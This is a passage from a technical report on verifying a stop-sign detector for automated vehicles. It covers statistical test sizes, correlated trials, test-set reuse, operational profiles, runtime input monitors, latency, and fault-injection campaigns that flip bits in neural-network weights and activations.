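| 5 | about 10,510 | 0.048% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 0.059% |

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest signs, but a good detector can easily fail it. If the true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the detector has only a 22% chance of finding all 2,995 signs. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate of about 0.0075%, roughly a thirteenth of the limit. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) therefore chooses sample sizes that give at least an 80% chance of passing at an assumed true rate. For a detector whose miss rate is half the limit, a test with about 19,400 signs and up to 12 permitted misses gives that chance.

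The developer has to fix the test plan in advance. Suppose the team tests 2,995 signs, finds one miss, and continues to 4,742 signs in the hope of seeing no more. A detector whose error rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances. Each further extension raises this probability.

### Signs, frames and drives as trials

The formulas hold only for independent trials, and the frames of a video are not independent, because misses cluster on particular signs. A detector that never detects 2% of signs and detects the rest in 97% of frames has a per-frame accuracy of 0.98 × 0.97, or 95%. It therefore meets SR1 but overlooks 20 signs in 1,000, which is twenty times the limit.

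A better trial is one approach to one stop sign. At 50 km/h, the trial fails if the tracking database has not confirmed the sign within the 34 metres (about 73 frames) available before braking. The exact rule for failure depends on the software that receives the detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed frames, with a collision after five more. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), increasing the share of detected frames beyond about 75% did not reduce collisions further, and the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

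Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much information is lost when data are correlated. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as approximately 1 + ρ(*B* − 1), where *B* is the number of observations in a group and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. For the detector above, with 170 frames per sign, ρ is about 0.39 if the remaining misses fall at random, and the design effect is about 67. The 17,000 frames in a test with 100 signs therefore give only as much information about frame accuracy as about 250 independent frames, and the 95% interval widens from ±0.3 to ±2.7 percentage points. There is also a 13% chance that the test includes no signs of the kind that the detector always misses, and so would not reveal the problem.

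Errors on different signs may also be correlated, because signs on the same drive share the weather, the low sun and the smear on the windscreen. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception, treats successive position errors as independent if precipitation causes them, but not if the reflectance of an oncoming car does, because the car's surface stays the same from one frame to the next.

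One remedy is to resample whole recordings. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) scores video models on about 27,000 trials from 704 videos. To estimate the uncertainty, it draws 704 videos at random with replacement, keeps all the trials from each drawn video, and recomputes the score. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. This works for frame accuracy or average precision, but it fails for a test without misses, because every resample also has no misses and the interval has zero width. In that case the developer can count each drive as one trial, which is conservative but requires many drives.

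In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested detectors that find cars in laser scans on two widely used driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. When they counted recorded sequences as the independent units, neither dataset was large enough to show that the detectors met any of the error limits. A developer who counted frames in the same data instead would report far more certainty than is justified.

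### Independent test data

A test set should contain different signs from the training set. If a random split puts frame 40 of an approach to a sign in the training data and frame 41 in the test data, the detector is tested on an image nearly identical to one it was trained on. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) avoids this for runway detection by splitting the images by runway. Under ISO's draft *Artificial intelligence — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), test sets should similarly be independent of training sets in what they depict, as far as is reasonably practical.

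Even a well-separated test set provides weaker evidence each time it is used. In the BSI use case, Hawkins trains many candidate models, tests them all on the internal test data and, of those that pass, picks the one with the best trade-off between missed and false detections. The chosen model's score on that data is probably too high, because it was chosen partly for happening to suit those images. Suppose a model whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test. With twenty such models and independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Results on a shared test set are correlated, so the chance is probably lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

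Hawkins handles this by having people outside the development team create a separate verification set. That protects the first verification, but if the model fails and the developers study the signs it missed, retrain it and run the same set again, the set has become development data. In the extreme case, they add the missed images to the training set and get a perfect score that is no evidence of how the model performs on other signs.

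Developers who expect several attempts can divide α among them. With five attempts at 1% each, a test without misses needs 4,603 signs instead of 2,995. This keeps the overall chance of a wrong pass below 5%, but only if the developers learn only whether the model passed each time. Once they look at individual failures, they need new signs. An assessor should therefore ask for a log of every run on the verification set, including the failed ones.

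### Results by condition and in use

The overall error rate depends on the mix of test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the numbers reversed measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats to every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy in use there would be 90.7%, which differs from both results even though both testers measured correctly.

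The weights form the operational profile, a statistical description of how often each condition will occur in use. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into small cells and weight each cell's estimate by the profile. A few broad conditions are enough to show the effect for the stop-sign detector. The figures below are invented, with 5,000 test signs in each condition.

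| Condition | Share of signs in use | Signs missed in the test | Miss rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 1 | 0.02% | 0.016% |
| Rain by day | 15% | 5 | 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Night | 4% | 10 | 0.2% | 0.008% |
| Fog | 1% | 150 | 3% | 0.030% |

The raw miss rate is 166 in 20,000, or 0.83%, while the weighted rate is 0.069%, below the limit of 0.1%. Fog accounts for 1% of the signs but over 40% of the expected misses. If the profile assigns 3% of signs to fog instead of 1%, and the share for clear days falls by the same amount, the weighted rate rises to 0.13% and exceeds the limit. A developer with limited weather records should therefore calculate the rate for several plausible profiles.

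The weighted rate also needs a confidence bound, and the binomial formula no longer applies directly. A cautious method is to compute an upper bound for each condition, using α/4 each time, and then take the weighted sum. For clear days, one miss in 5,000 signs gives a bound of about 0.13%. Weighted by 80%, this bound alone exceeds the limit. The developer needs more signs in clear daylight, where the detector performs best, because most of the driving happens in those conditions. Searching for difficult cases finds weaknesses faster but does little to lower this bound. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that tests chosen without regard to the profile may use up the testing budget on inputs that hardly ever occur.

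A weighted average can hide a dangerous condition, such as fog. The ISO draft requires developers to check robustness in each part of the domain against its own threshold. If every condition has to meet the limit, testing 2,995 signs in each without a miss is enough, because a detector that exceeds the limit in any condition has at most a 5% chance of passing there. But if the developer plans to keep the conditions that pass and exclude the rest from the operational design domain, six unacceptable conditions give about a 26% chance that at least one passes by luck. Dividing α by six keeps this chance to at most 5% and raises the number to 4,786 signs per condition. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses the same division to obtain error bounds that hold for all conditions at once.

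Testing all 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage in the BSI use case would take more than five million signs, even with the smaller number for each combination. The developer therefore has to group the combinations and justify the grouping, as with any equivalence class for a network.

Results from one condition can't replace a test in another. Patel and Jung set an uncertainty threshold above which their system rejected detections, so that the average share of wrong detections among those accepted stayed below a limit. They then applied the same threshold in another condition. When they counted frames, the share exceeded the limit at long range with thresholds chosen at short range, and in rain with thresholds chosen in clear weather. These failures are uncertain, because counting sequences instead didn't settle whether the share exceeded the limit. But under either count, the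 clear-weather data gave no assurance that the limit would hold in rain.

### What the BSI verification showed

Engineers compute average precision, for which Hawkins set the limit of 0.90, by varying the confidence score at which the detector reports a sign. At each setting they record the precision (the share of reported signs that are real) and the recall (the share of real signs that the detector reports), then average the precision over all levels of recall. A vehicle uses only one setting, so the developer still has to measure the misses and false detections at that setting before comparing the detector with SR1 and SR2.

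The third requirement, SR3, is harder to connect with average precision. SR3 allows a position error of 1.2 metres, while average precision relies on the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Hawkins says the developer has to calculate distances from the images and show that detections that violate SR3 fall below the overlap limit. For a sign 0.75 metres wide, a sideways error of 0.25 metres already reduces the overlap to 0.5, a common minimum for a correct detection. Overlap is much less sensitive to errors in distance along the road. If the vehicle estimates distance from the size of the box, a centred box with half the correct area also has an overlap of 0.5, but it places a sign that is 80 metres away at about 113 metres. For the same sign, an error of 1.2 metres leaves the overlap at 0.97. A detector could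 therefore score well and still violate SR3, unless another sensor or a map supplies the distance.

In the verification, the independent team added images of each condition at its extremes and of combinations that experts considered difficult, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The team altered existing photographs where real ones were unavailable. Because the team chose hard cases, the raw score on this set doesn't estimate performance in normal driving.

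In the haze test, the chosen model kept the required score up to a perturbation of 0.5. This suggests that the detector tolerates a moderate loss of contrast, and the vehicle's designers can use the result as a starting point when they set limits on fog.

The test is much weaker evidence about real fog, for which Hawkins uses haze as a stand-in. The developer would first have to establish which visibility in metres corresponds to a haze setting of 0.5. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. With a visibility of 200 metres, a sign keeps about 30% of its contrast at 80 metres and 74% at 20 metres. If the haze filter fades every pixel equally, it makes near signs too faint or distant signs too clear. Fog also scatters light from the vehicle's headlights back into the camera and leaves droplets on the lens.

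Fifty photographs altered to show twenty levels of haze still contain only fifty signs, so the altered images don't count as new trials. The stated aim of the test was to show that the detector is no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. A curve of precision against haze can't show this without results from human drivers on comparable scenes. Before claiming that the detector works in fog, the developer would also need recordings from foggy roads, with measured visibility, to check whether the detector's misses in synthetic haze predict its misses in real fog.

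### Testing an input monitor

The developer has to measure an input monitor's detection rate (the share of the detector's errors that it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that it flags) at the threshold that the vehicle will use. Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead, which summarises how well a score separates two groups across all thresholds. In Patel and Jung's rain data, the AUROC did not fall even though the chosen threshold did not meet its limit. Some thresholds that did meet the limit after a change of condition rejected most of the correct detections, so a low error rate among accepted outputs isn't enough. The developer also has to choose the threshold on different data from those used to test it.

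A monitor's alarms alone aren't enough to calculate its detection rate. The traffic-sign monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) raised no alarm for 95.42% of inputs, and 54.54% of its alarms were for real misclassifications. These figures imply that it caught errors on 2.5% of all inputs. That could be most of the network's errors or only a few, depending on its total error rate.

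A monitor can also be good at recognising unfamiliar inputs but poor at catching errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect monitor, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no others. They tested it with two networks, on standard image sets combined with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which contained new kinds of object, altered images or deliberate attacks. Even for new kinds of object, which the networks always got wrong, the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments, because the networks also made errors on familiar images. With altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly.

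The 7% depends on the mix of images, and the mix in road traffic could be much less favourable. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector always gets it wrong, while it also errs on 0.5% of familiar frames. A monitor that perfectly identified unfamiliar frames would then catch only about 17% of the errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) therefore evaluates monitors by whether they reject incorrect predictions, whether or not the input is familiar.

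Real monitors also have trouble recognising unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common detection method based on distances between internal representations reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped.

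The runway experiment of Dario and colleagues shows why both rates matter. One monitor compared simple image properties, such as brightness and saturation, with the training data. Another looked for unusual values inside the network. The researchers reported errors caught and correct outputs rejected as shares of all images. Dividing them by the numbers of wrong and correct outputs gives the two rates:

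| Test images | Monitor | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Unaltered | Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| Light synthetic fog | Image properties | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy synthetic fog | Image properties | 96% | 94% |
| Heavy synthetic fog | Values inside the network | 27% | 13% |

The image-property monitor's 96% in heavy fog exceeds the 80% of errors that the earlier claim requires an input monitor to flag, but it doesn't show that the monitor can distinguish the detector's errors from its correct outputs. The monitor rejected almost every image in heavy fog, and in all three tests it flagged correct outputs about as often as wrong ones. Rejecting almost every image may be acceptable where fog lies outside the operational design domain, as it did for this landing system, because the monitor then enforces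 a limit on use. The other monitor did better than chance but caught far fewer errors in heavy fog. Even with a third monitor, which checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the combination flagged 48% of wrong outputs and 39% of correct ones on unaltered images. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

A monitor is hard to test when its detector is good, because the monitor's detection rate can only be measured on the detector's errors. To support a detection rate above 80% at 95% confidence, the monitor must flag 14 out of 14 independent missed signs. If the detector misses one sign in 1,000, the developer needs about 14,000 signs to collect 14 misses. Deliberately difficult scenes produce misses faster, but the developer then has to show that the monitor is no better at flagging these misses than those that occur in ordinary driving.

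### Latency under load

A detector can pass every accuracy test on a workstation yet deliver its results too late in the vehicle. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) describes how an evaluation can hide this delay by assigning each detection to the moment when the camera took the picture, which leaves out the computing time. The developer should instead time-stamp each detection when it becomes available to the decision component and compare it with the sign's true position relative to the vehicle at that moment, so that delay appears as a position error. At 50 km/h, a delay of 100 milliseconds puts the sign 1.4 metres too far away unless the software corrects for the vehicle's own movement, and this error alone exceeds the 1.2 metres in SR3.

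Average computing time is a poor measure because delays can build up. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. If competing software slows the detector to 40 milliseconds per frame, each frame waits almost 7 milliseconds longer than the one before. The delay passes 100 milliseconds after a third of a second and exceeds two seconds after ten seconds. In two seconds, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. Software that discards old frames avoids the queue, but the accuracy test must then count each discarded frame as having no detection.

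The test therefore has to run on the vehicle's own chip, with the final version of the network and all the other software active. It should include periods when the chip is hot enough to reduce its clock speed and crowded streets that give the detector many boxes to process. The developer reports the share of results that miss the deadline and the longest delay. If no alarm is late in 2,995 independent trials, the rate of late alarms is below 0.1% at 95% confidence for that level of load. Thousands of alarms in one overloaded minute are not independent trials, because the same overload affects all of them. The longest possible delay may be longer than any observed in the test, so a claim that an alarm is never late also needs an analysis of the software's scheduling.

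## Fault injection in hardware, weights and activations

Engineers measure how well the range check catches corrupted values by corrupting the detector's weights and activations thousands of times and counting how often the check raises an alarm before the vehicle misses a sign. The result applies to the vehicle only if the injected faults resemble those that will occur in its chip on the road.

### The steps of a campaign

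Engineers first choose a fault model, which states what part of the hardware goes wrong, how many bits change and for how long. Augusto da Silva (2022), in *EDA Tools and Methodologies for Reliable Nanoelectronic Systems*, lists four models for hardware analysis under ISO 26262. A signal can be stuck permanently at 0 or at 1. A particle can flip a stored bit, which stays wrong until overwritten, or send a brief pulse through a logic gate. Software fault injection campaigns usually represent these faults as flipped bits in weights or activations. Faults in the camera or its data link need other methods.

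The fault population contains every fault that the fault model allows. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights has 800 million possible single-bit weight faults, and each can be combined with different frames. Engineers therefore draw a random sample, normally giving each bit the same chance. In *Whose fault is it?*, Efody recommends giving a larger share of the sample to rare circuit elements with very high failure rates, such as unprotected memories. Engineers then have to weight the results back to the true proportions when they calculate the final figure.

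Injecting a fault takes a few lines of code. In *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*, Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026) flip two bits in a random weight to imitate a memory fault, generate one video, and then restore the weight. For a computational fault, they flip one bit in a layer's output at a chosen step. The program should also confirm that it injected every planned fault, because a failed injection would otherwise look like a fault that the network tolerated.

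Engineers then compare the result with a fault-free run on the same input. Both runs should use the same processor and batch size, because either can affect the arithmetic. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) reports slightly different numbers of infinite and invalid values across processors and batch sizes.

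The comparison puts each fault into one of four classes. A masked fault leaves the output correct, a detected fault raises an alarm, silent data corruption gives a wrong output without an alarm, and a crash stops the program. The developer has to define "wrong" beforehand. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any changed token (a word or part of a word) as silent data corruption. A similar rule for the stop-sign detector would count every box that moved by a pixel. A more sensible test is whether the tracking database still confirms the sign before the vehicle has to brake.

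Suppose 10,000 random weight flips give these invented results:

| Stop sign | Alarm from the range check | Class | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed in time | No | Masked | 9,500 |
| Confirmed in time | Yes | Masked, with an unnecessary alarm | 60 |
| Lost | Yes, in time | Detected | 380 |
| Lost | No | Silent data corruption | 20 |
| No output | No | Crash | 40 |

The range check caught 380 of the 400 faults that lost a sign without a crash, or 95%. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is about 93%, which is enough for the 90% in the earlier claim. But the crashes also lose the sign. Unless another mechanism detects that the program has stopped and brings the vehicle to a safe state in time, the crashes must be counted too. The share caught then falls to 380 of 440, or 86%, which is too low to support the claim.

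Diagnostic coverage under ISO 26262 uses a different denominator. Efody gives the formula as

Diagnostic coverage = (1 − λ_RF / λ) × 100%

where λ is the component's total failure rate and λ_RF is the rate of residual faults, those that can violate a safety goal despite the mechanism. If all the bits are equally likely to flip and another mechanism handles the crashes, the coverage is 1 − 20/10,000, or 99.8%. The higher figure credits the 9,560 faults that did no harm.

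Engineers express these rates in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours of operation. Augusto da Silva gives the example of a 131,072-bit memory with a raw rate of 3.715 FIT. An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a flipped one. Crediting the ECC with 99% coverage, a value taken from ISO 26262's recommendations, reduces the rate to 0.037 FIT. A range check for a particular network has no such standard value, so its coverage has to be measured in its own fault injection campaign.

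### Exponent bits and mantissa bits

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The exponent sets the power of two, and the mantissa sets the digits that it multiplies. The weight 0.02 is stored as roughly 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. Flipping one of its bits has the following effect:

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
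| Second exponent bit | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Sixth exponent bit | 0.32 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.028 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.02, changed by about 0.000000002 |

Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. When the network adds up its weighted inputs, the term from this weight is then far larger than the rest of the sum. The second exponent bit is already 1 in this weight, so flipping it shrinks the weight almost to zero. The network then behaves as if one of its millions of connections were missing, which seldom matters.

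Activations have a wider range of values than weights. In an activation of 3.0, the top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it reduces the value to almost zero, while the second exponent bit is 0, and flipping it raises the value to about 5.5 × 10¹⁹. The damage therefore depends on the original value as well as the bit's position.

### A range check on three image classifiers

Geissler and colleagues, a group from Intel and the University of British Columbia, built one of the earlier safety arguments for a range check. They divided it into detection of the fault, mitigation of its effect, and the severity of any remaining error. For each fault type *i*, they write

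P_loss(*i*) = P_failure(*i*) × [(1 − P_detection(*i*)) + (1 − P_mitigation(*i*))]

Risk = Σ P_loss(*i*) × Severity(*i*)

P_failure is the probability that the fault occurs, which the range check can't change. Adding the two brackets counts a fault twice if the mechanism neither detects nor mitigates it. With detection and mitigation both at 99%, the sum is 2%, a small, harmless overestimate of the 1.99% that independent probabilities would give. But for a mechanism that does nothing, the formula gives a loss probability of twice P_failure, so it suits only mechanisms that already work well.

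The experiments used three image classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet) and 1,000 test images from 20 ImageNet classes. The researchers set the range check's limits using 143,000 training images, then confirmed that without faults, none of the 1,000 test images raised an alarm.

The detection experiment consisted of ten runs of 10,000 injections. Each injection flipped one of the 32 bits and left the activations uncorrected. Precision is the share of alarms in which the classification was wrong, and recall is the share of wrong classifications that raised an alarm. Both exclude runs that produced infinite or invalid numbers.

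| Network | Place of the fault | Faults causing a wrong class | Precision | Recall | Wrong classes due to the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Weights | 1.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Activations | 1.3% | 98.0% | 100% | 96.1% |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 2.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| VGG-16 | Activations | 1.6% | 82.0% | 100% | 39.7% |
| AlexNet | Weights | 2.2% | 100% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
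| AlexNet | Activations | 1.3% | 91.3% | 99.4% | 24.5% |

Recall corresponds to the share of dangerous flips in the earlier claim, and all six values are well above 90%. This is strong evidence that a range check detects dangerous single-bit flips in networks of this type. The last column agrees with the arithmetic above, since dangerous flips in weights almost always hit the top exponent bit, while those in activations are spread over several bits.

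The precision figures are less useful for a vehicle because every test image contained a fault. On the road, perhaps one frame in many billions contains a fault, so almost all alarms will be false unless fault-free frames almost never exceed the limits. A thousand images without an alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.3% per image. At 30 frames a second, that could still mean one false alarm every 11 seconds, while the earlier claim allows one in 1,000 hours.

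The researchers compared five mitigation methods for replacing an out-of-range activation. Ranger cuts it back to the limit, and Clipper sets it to zero. Backflip estimates which bit flipped and chooses a replacement accordingly. Of the other two methods, one rescales the large values and the other replaces them with an average from unaffected parts of the same layer.

These tests covered only the sign bit and the eight exponent bits, because flips in the mantissa had caused no wrong classifications. The error rates are therefore about four times higher than in the table, and the two sets are not directly comparable. The researchers number the bits from the sign bit downwards, so their bit 1 is the top exponent bit, which Chai and colleagues call bit 30.

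With ten faults per image, unprotected networks misclassified at least 50% of images after weight faults and at least 32% after activation faults. Clipper and Backflip reduced these rates to about 1% or less for weight faults and below 0.5% for activation faults. Ranger was much less effective against weight faults, particularly in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A corrupted weight can push a whole region of activations out of range. Ranger fills that region with the highest permitted value, whereas Clipper removes it. The replacement value therefore needs its own test, even when two range checks use the same limits and detect the same faults.

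Range restriction did not eliminate all runs that produced infinite or invalid numbers. With ten weight faults, such runs fell from 15% to 0.2% in ResNet-50 but stayed at about 22% in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet. Geissler and colleagues assume that a fallback system or a repeated computation handles these cases. A safety argument that uses their result needs evidence that the vehicle has such a fallback.

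The severity assessment used a ResNet-50 retrained on traffic-camera images with 11 classes, including pedestrians, bikes, cars and background. The classes fell into three groups: vulnerable road users, other road users and background. Misclassifying an object into a less vulnerable group, such as a pedestrian as a car, counted as critical and had a severity of about 1. All other misclassifications had a severity of about 0.

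These tests again covered only the sign and exponent bits. Weight faults mostly caused other classes to be misclassified as cars, which was usually not critical, while activation faults most often caused objects to be misclassified as background, which was always critical. Fewer than 41% of the wrong classifications from weight faults were critical, compared with up to 78% for activation faults. Range restriction reduced critical and non-critical errors in roughly the same proportion, so the remaining errors were no more severe on average than those without it.

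The severity scale suits a system in which extra caution does no harm. The stop-sign detector can cause a rear-end collision by detecting a sign that isn't there, so its developer would have to give false detections a severity above zero.

### How many faults to inject

In the mitigation tests, Geissler and colleagues applied each of 500 weight-fault configurations to all 1,000 images. The resulting 500,000 classifications amount to far fewer independent trials, because the same corrupted weight tends to cause errors on most of the images or none of them. If each fault had the same outcome on every image, the test would contain only 500 trials. ResNet-50's error rate of 1.8% becomes roughly 7% when only the sign and exponent bits are tested. At 7%, the 95% margin with 500 trials would be ±2.2 percentage points. Treating all the classifications as independent gives ±0.07 points, which would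 be about thirty times too narrow.

The shortage of faults is worse for the dangerous flips, those in the top exponent bit. If the 500 single faults were spread evenly over nine bit positions, only about 56 hit that bit. Even if a mechanism had handled all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such flips would be about 5%. The activation tests sampled faults much better, using 100,000 different faults on one image each, but they still reused the same 1,000 images.

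Statistical fault injection fixes the sample size in advance. For a large population, the formula is

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *p* is the expected rate, *e* is the margin and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting *p* to 0.5, the worst case, and *e* to 0.01 gives 9,604 faults. The size of a large population hardly matters. A population of 9.4 million faults lowers the number only to about 9,594, whereas a margin of ±0.1 points raises it to 960,400.

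A margin of ±1 percentage point is useless for an expected rate of 0.5%, because it can't distinguish a rate of zero from one of 1.5%. With the expected rate in the formula, the sample is only 191 faults, which would produce about one silent corruption on average and have a 38% chance of producing none. A margin of ±0.1 points requires about 19,100 faults, and ±0.05 points, a tenth of the expected rate, requires about 76,400.

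To test the range check, the developer mainly needs enough dangerous faults. To support a claim of 90% coverage at 95% confidence, the check must catch all of 29 dangerous flips. If 0.5% of random flips are dangerous, that takes about 5,800 injections, and a claim of 99% coverage would take about 60,000.

Efody suggests enlarging the sample when the result is too close to the target to decide. As with performance tests, the plan has to allow for this from the start. Even a correctly calculated margin of error doesn't account for bias in the sample. *Application-Level Resilience Modeling for HPC Fault Tolerance* (2017) reports that the share of correct outcomes for one scientific program was 62% with 1,000 injections and 78% with 6,000. The 95% margins are only about ±3 and ±1 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A developer who sees such a jump should check how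 the tool selects faults before injecting more.

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of injections by taking into account how a bit flip's effect depends on the original value. For each layer and bit position, it records how often each value occurs, then divides the values into intervals within which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It estimates a risk *r* for each interval from the size of that change. An interval containing a share *W* of the values receives injections in proportion to *W*√(*r*(1 − *r*)). The final estimate weights each interval's measured failure rate by *W*.

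Suppose 95% of a layer's values have a risk of 0.1% and the other 5% have a risk of 50%. The method would put about 45% of the injections into the small group, because the outcome there is much harder to predict. Weighting by *W* then keeps this group from dominating the result.

For activation faults, TreeFI reduced the number of injections by an average factor of 44.9, and by up to 72.1, compared with an earlier statistical method. On ResNet8, a small image classifier, TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while the earlier method needed 740,354 injections and over seven hours. For weights, whose values vary less, the average reduction was a factor of 11.2. ResNet8 was also small enough for the researchers to inject all 9.4 million possible activation faults, and TreeFI's estimates stayed within the target of ±1 percentage point at 99% confidence.

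That check makes the savings credible, but it covers one small network. On larger networks, the researchers could only compare TreeFI with other statistical methods. Of 88 combinations of settings tested on ResNet8, 28 missed the target, mostly because they concentrated the injections on too few intervals. The published tests cover only single-bit flips in 32-bit numbers and use the same one-point target margin, which is too coarse for a rate of 0.5%. A developer could set a smaller margin and still save injections, though no campaign has measured how many.

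### Beyond single random bit flips

Engineers often object that real faults are not single random bit flips. The objection is strongest for weights, because many chips protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC). A common type of ECC corrects any single flip and detects any pair, so a single flip never reaches the network. *ReaLM* (2025) therefore leaves out memory faults and models only brief errors in computation. Coalson and colleagues keep memory faults but flip two bits, the smallest number that this type of ECC can't correct. Because it still detects the pair, two flips corrupt the output only if the system ignores the detected error.

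ECC also changes the coverage of the range check. Suppose dangerous faults occur at 8 FIT in the weight memory and 2 FIT in the arithmetic units, and the check catches 95% of the first and 60% of the second. Weighted by rate, its coverage is 88%. If ECC then removes 99% of the memory faults, most of the remaining faults come from the arithmetic units, and the check's coverage falls to about 61%. The vehicle is safer, because the rate of uncaught faults falls from 1.2 to 0.8 FIT. However, a campaign that injects only weight flips would still give a coverage of 95%.

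Computational faults can also corrupt many values at once. Researchers find realistic patterns by placing chips in a neutron beam, which produces many years' worth of particle strikes in days. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) covers the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of operation on the ground and adds fault models in which several parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU) produce errors together. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022) uses patterns from beam tests and circuit simulations, in which one fault corrupts one or more whole lines of a layer's output. Many moderately wrong values could mislead the detector even if they all stay within the permitted range. Once engineers know such patterns, they can inject them in software with almost as little effort as single bit flips.

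Adding more independent flips is a poor substitute for these patterns. In Chai and colleagues' tests, one fault disturbed 21.7% of runs on average and eight faults disturbed 85.6%. If each fault had an independent 21.7% chance of disturbing a run, eight would disturb 85.9%, so the extra flips revealed almost nothing new. Very large numbers of flips may still matter for deliberate attacks. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a competing detection method, reports that range-restriction methods miss 10 to 15% more faults than its own and degrade beyond 200 flips.

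Permanent faults need separate tests. *ReaLM* leaves them out because they are relatively easy to detect, but that holds only if the vehicle runs a suitable self-test often enough. If the top mantissa bit of a multiplier's result is stuck at 1, the multiplier can inflate a result by up to half in every frame, and a range check may not catch it. A periodic calculation with a known answer would reveal the fault. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues, 2022) provides a framework for injecting permanent faults into a GPU's registers and arithmetic units while it runs an image network.

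The level at which faults are injected also limits the conclusions. Changing a weight or activation in the network's software is fast but leaves out faults in the instructions that move data. Chai and colleagues instead flip bits in the registers that a GPU's instructions use. Of 200 silent corruptions, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses, for example when the processor stored a correct number in the wrong place. A range check may miss such an error because the number itself is normal. Simulating the processor's internal circuits would be more exact but can take orders of magnitude longer, and manufacturers rarely publish the design of their latest chips. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) injects faults at the level of the network and treats that choice as a limit on its conclusions.

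Despite these objections, single-bit campaigns are useful for finding weak layers and rejecting a bad mechanism with little effort. But a claim about the vehicle's failure rate also needs multi-value and permanent faults, weighted by how often they occur in the chip.

### Transformers

Almost all language models and many newer vision systems use transformers, networks that relate all parts of an input to one another. Recent campaigns confirm that the top exponent bit is the main weakness of these networks too. In one of the video models tested by Coalson and colleagues, memory faults that included this bit reduced quality scores by 46.3% on average, compared with at most 3.4% for faults that didn't. When Chai and colleagues flipped the same bit in GPU registers, the rate of silent corruption reached about 24% in the GPT2 and Llama3.2 language models, compared with less than 1% for low-order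 bits.

Flipping the low-order bits still crashed about 17% of the runs, because registers also hold addresses and counters, where a small change can matter as much as a large one. This problem does not arise in *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran and Baradaran, 2025), which deals only with stored weights. The method replaces each weight's lowest bit with a parity bit, which shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even. This detects any single flip without extra memory and with almost no loss of accuracy, but two flips in the same weight cancel out and go undetected.

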